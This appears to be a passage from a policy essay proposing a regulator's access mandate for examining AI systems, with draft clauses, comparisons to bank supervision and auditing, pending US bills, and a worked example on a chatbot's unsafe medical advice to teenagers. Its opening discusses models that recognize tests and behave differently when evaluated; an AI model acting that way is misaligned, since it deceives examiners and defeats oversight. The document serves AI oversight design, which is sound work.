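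Punishment should depend on whether the developer knew its model behaved differently in tests, but compensation should not. A developer that did not know has not deceived anyone, so a fine for obstructing the examination would be unfair. It should still lose the benefit of the misleading result. If a hiring tool looks fair in the test but the logs show that it marked down older applicants, the judge should give more weight to the logs, and the applicant should not have to prove why the two differ. The developer chose how to train the model and is in a much better position to investigate.

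A harder case is a model that has passed every test but whose outputs often indicate that it may be in a test, since its results may not show how it will behave after release. If the regulator has to prove the model dangerous, a dangerous one may reach the public, but if the developer has to prove it safe, a safe one may never be released. It seems reasonable to put most of the burden on the developer, which profits from the release, as long as it can meet that burden with other evidence. For example, it could show that its safeguards would limit the damage even if the model misbehaved, or release the model to a small group first and share the logs.

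Developers could reasonably object that this penalizes those that look for test awareness and publish what they find, since a company that never looked would have nothing to disclose. A regulator could remove the advantage of not looking by requiring every developer to measure test awareness before an examination, and by treating a missing measurement at least as seriously as a bad one. The regulator would then be justified in punishing a developer that knew its model recognized the tests and let the examiner rely on them anyway.

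## Writing an access mandate: what to take from discovery and what to change

A regulator with an access mandate could settle in advance many of the terms that litigants have had to fight over one motion at a time. The draft below starts by copying discovery as closely as possible. Its deadlines and other numbers are untested judgments. The most developed American proposal, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), offers some wording to copy and some to avoid.

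### A first draft

#### Opening the examination

> The regulator may order that an examiner of its choice examine a named AI system. A responsible official must sign the order and certify that it is justified.

This is modeled on a litigant's freedom to choose its own expert and questions, which the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in lacked. The signature requirement comes from Rule 26(g), which covers requests as well as answers, and should discourage an official from making speculative requests to benefit a competitor.

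> To trigger access, the order must state a question about the system and a specific reason for concern, such as a repeatable test result, an incident or a pattern of complaints.

This serves the same purpose as the plausibility test for a complaint, but an outsider can meet it without seeing inside the system, so they don't need access in order to qualify for it. The words "such as" matter because a narrow definition can leave incidents out. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53 because the law defines a critical safety incident too narrowly to cover it.

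The examiner starts by querying the named version of the model and reviewing the developer's existing test results and a sample of output logs. If these don't answer the question, the regulator may order access to the model's internals, fine-tuning, or a search of the training data, all on the developer's machines. Each order must set the type of access, the number and speed of queries, and the computing power together.

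The two stages follow Judge Scheindlin's approach to the five backup tapes, and they stop a regulator from demanding everything at once. NTIA's *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024) lists documentation, data, code and models as the minimum that a comprehensive evaluation may need, but a single question usually needs less. The last sentence follows a recommendation by Goyal and colleagues and prevents an order that grants access to model weights without the hardware to run them.

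#### Setting the terms

> Deadlines: The developer has 7 days to object, 10 days to open query access and 14 days to produce documents.

Rule 34 normally allows 30 days for a response, which is a long time when a developer may replace the model within months. The FRONTIER Act provides for "timely access" by auditors, but a developer could argue for weeks about what "timely" means.

> The developer pays the cost of providing access, and the regulator pays the examiner. If the second stage is unusually expensive, the regulator also pays part of the developer's costs.

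American litigants normally pay for their own production, and the last sentence is modeled on the cost-sharing in *Zubulake*. Under the House bill, the developer would hire and pay its auditor. The bill forbids tying the fee to the audit's result, but a developer could still choose an auditor known for being lenient.

> A standard protective order governs confidentiality from the first day. Weights stay on the developer's machines. The developer must justify any confidentiality label the examiner challenges. The developer may not read the examiner's prompts.

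A standard order would avoid the kind of months-long negotiation that the newspapers and OpenAI had over an inspection protocol. It should also guarantee that the examiner can take notes, even if the notes have to stay on site. The House bill lets a developer restrict note-taking during the annual audit, which could leave the auditor with no record of the evidence for its conclusions.

> On receiving the order, the developer must keep a complete copy of the named version, including its instructions, filters and supporting data, and stop deleting relevant logs.

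This is a litigation hold, which guards against losing the model version that caused the problem. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time. The House bill requires developers to keep each annual audit report for as long as they deploy a frontier model, plus five years, but an old report can't replace the model itself.

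#### Getting answers and publishing them

> Each answer must be complete. A senior officer must sign it after asking the engineers who would know, and it must list the tools, datasets and earlier tests that bear on the question. An evasive answer counts as a refusal.

This combines the signature rule, the duty to prepare a corporate representative, and Rule 37's treatment of evasion. It targets answers that are literally true but leave out any mention of a smaller search the company could have run.

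> The two sides must confer within 2 days of an objection. If they still disagree, a standing neutral with technical training decides within 5 working days, based on letters of up to 3 pages. Either side may appeal to a court. The examination continues in the meantime, unless the neutral finds that continuing would cause irreversible harm.

The neutral is a special master appointed before any dispute arises. If the neutral ruled within days, rather than the months that the dispute over the ChatGPT logs took, developers would have much less to gain from objecting. The process also gives the developer a hearing before any penalty, as *Patel* requires.

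> A developer that refuses to comply with the neutral pays a daily fine that rises with its revenue. The regulator may give the developer's own tests no weight and may restrict the system until the examination is complete.

Like the sanctions in Rule 37, these should make refusing more expensive than a bad result.

> Within 30 days after testing ends, the regulator publishes the question, methods, results, limits on access and the reason for each redaction. Before publication, the developer gets 7 days to correct errors and propose redactions. The neutral settles any disagreement.

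As with a Rule 35 medical report, publishing every result would prevent selective reporting. The neutral would stop a company from deciding alone what the public may read, which Anthropic could do in METR's reviews.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Discovery serves disputes about things that have already happened. A trigger based on incidents and complaints would come too late for a new model, so the mandate also needs examinations that require no suspicion, perhaps once a year and before the release of a model with major new capabilities. Preservation also has to start earlier, because a company may not expect a lawsuit when it releases a model. The company should keep every released version for, say, five years, even if no one complains.

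A court usually decides a case once, but an AI system keeps changing, so examinations would have to be repeated. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that each finding be published with its assumptions and lapse automatically when they no longer hold. The publication clause should require this. Examiners would also need new test questions each time. Because repeated examinations need steady funding, the costs clause should add an annual levy on large developers. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is similarly funded by levies on the banks it supervises.

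A plaintiff has money at stake and so a reason to keep looking for evidence, but a regulator's examiner gains little from finding a fault. To make up for some of that missing incentive, the mandate should let anyone petition for an examination and require the regulator to answer within 30 days, with reasons that a court can review. For the most important models, the regulator could also pay a second team solely to look for mistakes in examinations that found no faults.

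Most lawsuits also end privately. Only about 1 percent of federal civil cases reach trial, and evidence not filed with the court usually stays confidential. *Bartz v. Anthropic*, with its elaborate inspection room, settled before trial in 2025 for $1.5 billion. A settlement can suit both parties, but they don't include the people a safety examination protects. The regulator should therefore be able to negotiate a fine or a repair schedule, but not whether to publish the finding. Cofone and Strandburg distinguish three audiences that use the same information differently: the public, the people a system makes decisions about, and competitors. The regulator could publish failure rates for everyone and show technical details only to vetted experts.

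The clauses on full answers, confidentiality, disputes and refusal need little change, because a company that would rather not share evidence behaves much the same whether a plaintiff or a regulator asks for it.

### Three rival models

#### Bank supervision

Government examiners work with the largest American banks all year. They can see nearly any record without saying what they suspect, they get to know the business, and they can often get a problem fixed in a meeting. Banks rarely fight them over access because the same agencies control so much else that a bank needs. An AI regulator in this position could learn about models that a company uses only internally, which discovery can't uncover because an outsider would not know to ask about them.

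However, bank examiners' findings are mostly confidential, and banks do not always fix the problems examiners find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times the average for its peers, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Continuous supervision also takes far more expert staff than the EU's AI Office has.

#### Embedded evaluators

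A company can also let outside evaluators work inside it with much the same access as its employees. Goyal and colleagues cite Anthropic's September 2026 partnership with the consulting firm Accenture when discussing this idea. The main advantage of embedding evaluators is that they can investigate anything unexpected immediately. Someone writing a discovery request has to guess what exists, but an embedded evaluator can watch a model during training and ask engineers about what they see.

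The company can usually end the arrangement, though, and an evaluator who works there for a year may come to share its assumptions. An access mandate could make embedding more credible by protecting evaluators who report to the regulator and requiring the neutral's approval before a company removes an evaluator.

#### Professional auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* offers the most complete alternative, envisioning an industry of private auditors with deep access to non-public information. They would examine the whole organization, including its security, internal use of AI and safety decisions, because a company can handle a model carelessly even if the model passes its tests. The first of the paper's four levels of assurance is the best of current practice and would be the baseline for frontier AI. The second relies less on the company's own statements and is the near-term goal for leading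 developers.

Auditors can also check that a problem gets fixed, which courts often do not. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, imagine an insurer whose AI system charges some neighborhoods too much. An auditor uses customers' complaints to design tests, confirms the pattern, and traces it to old data from when more young drivers lived there. Later audits check that the premiums have come down, whereas a plaintiff's expert might have stopped after proving the overcharging.

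Audits are weakest when a company lies. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the fourth level, and the paper considers the top two levels not yet feasible. Auditors may also depend on the companies they audit for their pay, and the paper urges work on payment methods that reduce this dependence. It also recommends an "auditor of auditors" for AI, similar to the board Congress created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of public companies after Enron's auditor failed to stop the company's accounting fraud.

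Professional auditing is probably best for routine checks, because it scales better than government supervision and is more independent than embedding. Compelled examination is more useful when a company blocks its auditor, a serious incident occurs, or the auditor's conclusion looks wrong.

### Security, cost and delay

Security is the developers' best objection. Each examiner is one more person whom a thief could bribe or hack, and the risk grows if dozens of agencies can send their own. Keeping weights on the developer's machines addresses much of this risk, and many examinations will need only queries to the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers, who are hired to break into their systems. But companies choose those people themselves. Agencies should share one examination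 where they can, to limit the number of examiners, and the developer should be able to challenge an examiner with poor security.

The financial cost is small for the companies that matter most. The FRONTIER Act reserves its heaviest duties for developers that have taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. A $2 million examination would be at most 0.02 percent of that spending. The demand on engineers' time is a more serious problem, because the few people who understand a system well enough to answer questions may also be the ones who would fix it. Smaller developers should get longer deadlines.

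Developers also worry that a regulator could delay a useful model indefinitely by repeatedly asking for more information. An examination should not stop a release unless the regulator separately shows a serious risk, and the examination should lapse if the regulator misses its own deadlines. Some models will therefore reach the public before their examination is finished. That seems acceptable for most products, which a company can change or withdraw later. It is much harder to accept when a developer plans to publish the weights, because the developer cannot take them back.

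### Pending audit bills

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, after releasing an earlier draft with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The bill would require two levels of audit. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would hire an auditor each year to check whether they had followed their own safety framework. The largest developers would also hire an independent verification organization, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework was good enough. It would report to the department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.

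Both kinds of auditor would get access to the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for their work. The verification organization would have to disclose any material limit on its access. It could lose its license if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This gives it a strong reason to report the problems it finds. The maximum penalty for breaking the transparency and annual audit rules is $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation.

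The bill's drafting has some problems. One provision gives the department only a redacted copy of the annual audit, while another seems to require the unredacted version. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, some very capable models could fall below it.

The bill had not become law by late November, when Goyal and colleagues still described it as a proposal. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a committee to take it up in September and hoped to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Saxena reported on September 17 that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

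The bill would also override state rules on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, with exceptions that include the protection of minors. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that the override isn't tied to the federal duties, so if a court struck down those duties, states still could not replace them. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, nevertheless called the bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

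Illinois could lose the most from this. Its legislature passed SB 315, which requires independent audits, unlike the California and New York laws. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes the federal draft as building on that requirement. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted in June that the governor was expected to sign the bill soon. Virginia also has a law about verification organizations, but it imposes no requirements.

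A rival federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have the government do the testing through a program in the Energy Department. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the program would try to break models' safeguards and, where feasible, arrange blind evaluations. Developers could not release a covered model without taking part. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, which is the maximum under the House bill.

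### A worked example: medical advice to minors

Suppose a regulator suspects that a popular chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to teenagers. The FRONTIER Act would be little help because it covers only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. But a state could act under its own law, since the bill leaves states room to protect minors. Suppose also that a state has adopted the draft mandate with the changes above.

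On February 22, 2027, a pediatricians' association petitions the regulator, citing 14 cases in which teenagers followed the chatbot's bad advice about medicines or dieting. The regulator's staff send 200 health questions from accounts registered to 15-year-olds and get seven dangerous answers. On March 8 the regulator orders an examination of how often the current version gives dangerous advice to users aged 13 to 17, and why. The developer must immediately preserve that version, its filters and its logs.

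The order covers 20,000 conversations about health from minors' accounts. On March 15 the developer objects that these contain children's private medical information, and offers to search them with its own classifier and report the totals. The regulator replies that it could not tell what the classifier had missed. They confer on March 17, fail to agree, and send their letters to the neutral on March 19.

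On March 26, the neutral orders the developer to draw the sample by a method the examiner can verify, remove identifying details and keep the conversations on its premises. Two pediatricians will read every conversation that either side's classifier flags, plus a random 2,000 of the rest. The order exposes far fewer conversations than the regulator wanted but still tests the classifiers.

The classifiers flag 1,100 conversations, and the pediatricians judge 130 of them dangerous. They find none among the 2,000 others, so by the rule of three the classifiers probably missed no more than 28 in the whole sample. The rate of dangerous conversations is therefore at least 0.65 percent in the sample, and probably no more than about 0.9 percent across all such conversations. Minors have 3 million health conversations with the chatbot each month, so even 0.65 percent means 19,500 dangerous ones.

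Meanwhile, query access opens on March 18. The examiner asks each of 500 questions 12 times in new conversations and 12 times after 20 earlier messages. Dangerous answers are eight times as common in the long conversations. From the logs and queries, the examiner can tell how often the problem occurs but not why, so on April 5 the regulator orders the second stage. The examiner then repeats each question four times in each setting with the developer's safety filter turned off.

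| Test | Queries | Dangerous answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New conversation, filter on | 6,000 | 30 | 0.5% |
| Long conversation, filter on | 6,000 | 240 | 4.0% |
| New conversation, filter off | 2,000 | 82 | 4.1% |
| Long conversation, filter off | 2,000 | 84 | 4.2% |

The filter blocks almost nine in ten dangerous answers in new conversations but hardly any in long ones. Testing ends on April 16 after 16,000 queries, and the examiner never needs the weights.

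The developer receives the draft report on April 23 and has until April 30 to respond. It corrects a mistake about when it introduced the filter, and asks the regulator to withhold the filter's settings and the most dangerous prompts. The regulator agrees, since publishing them could help people get around the filter. On May 14, 67 days after the order, the regulator publishes the finding that the filter largely fails in long conversations, along with the table, the rate in real use and the reasons for both redactions. It also explains that the examination did not establish how many teenagers acted on the advice.

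The developer repairs the filter on May 28, so the finding no longer describes the current product. On June 14 the examiner starts a new test with 500 fresh questions in long conversations. This time 9 of 6,000 answers (0.15 percent) are dangerous, and the regulator publishes the result beside the original finding. A family whose child was hurt in February can still cite the May report in a lawsuit, which would give them a much better chance of getting past a motion to dismiss.
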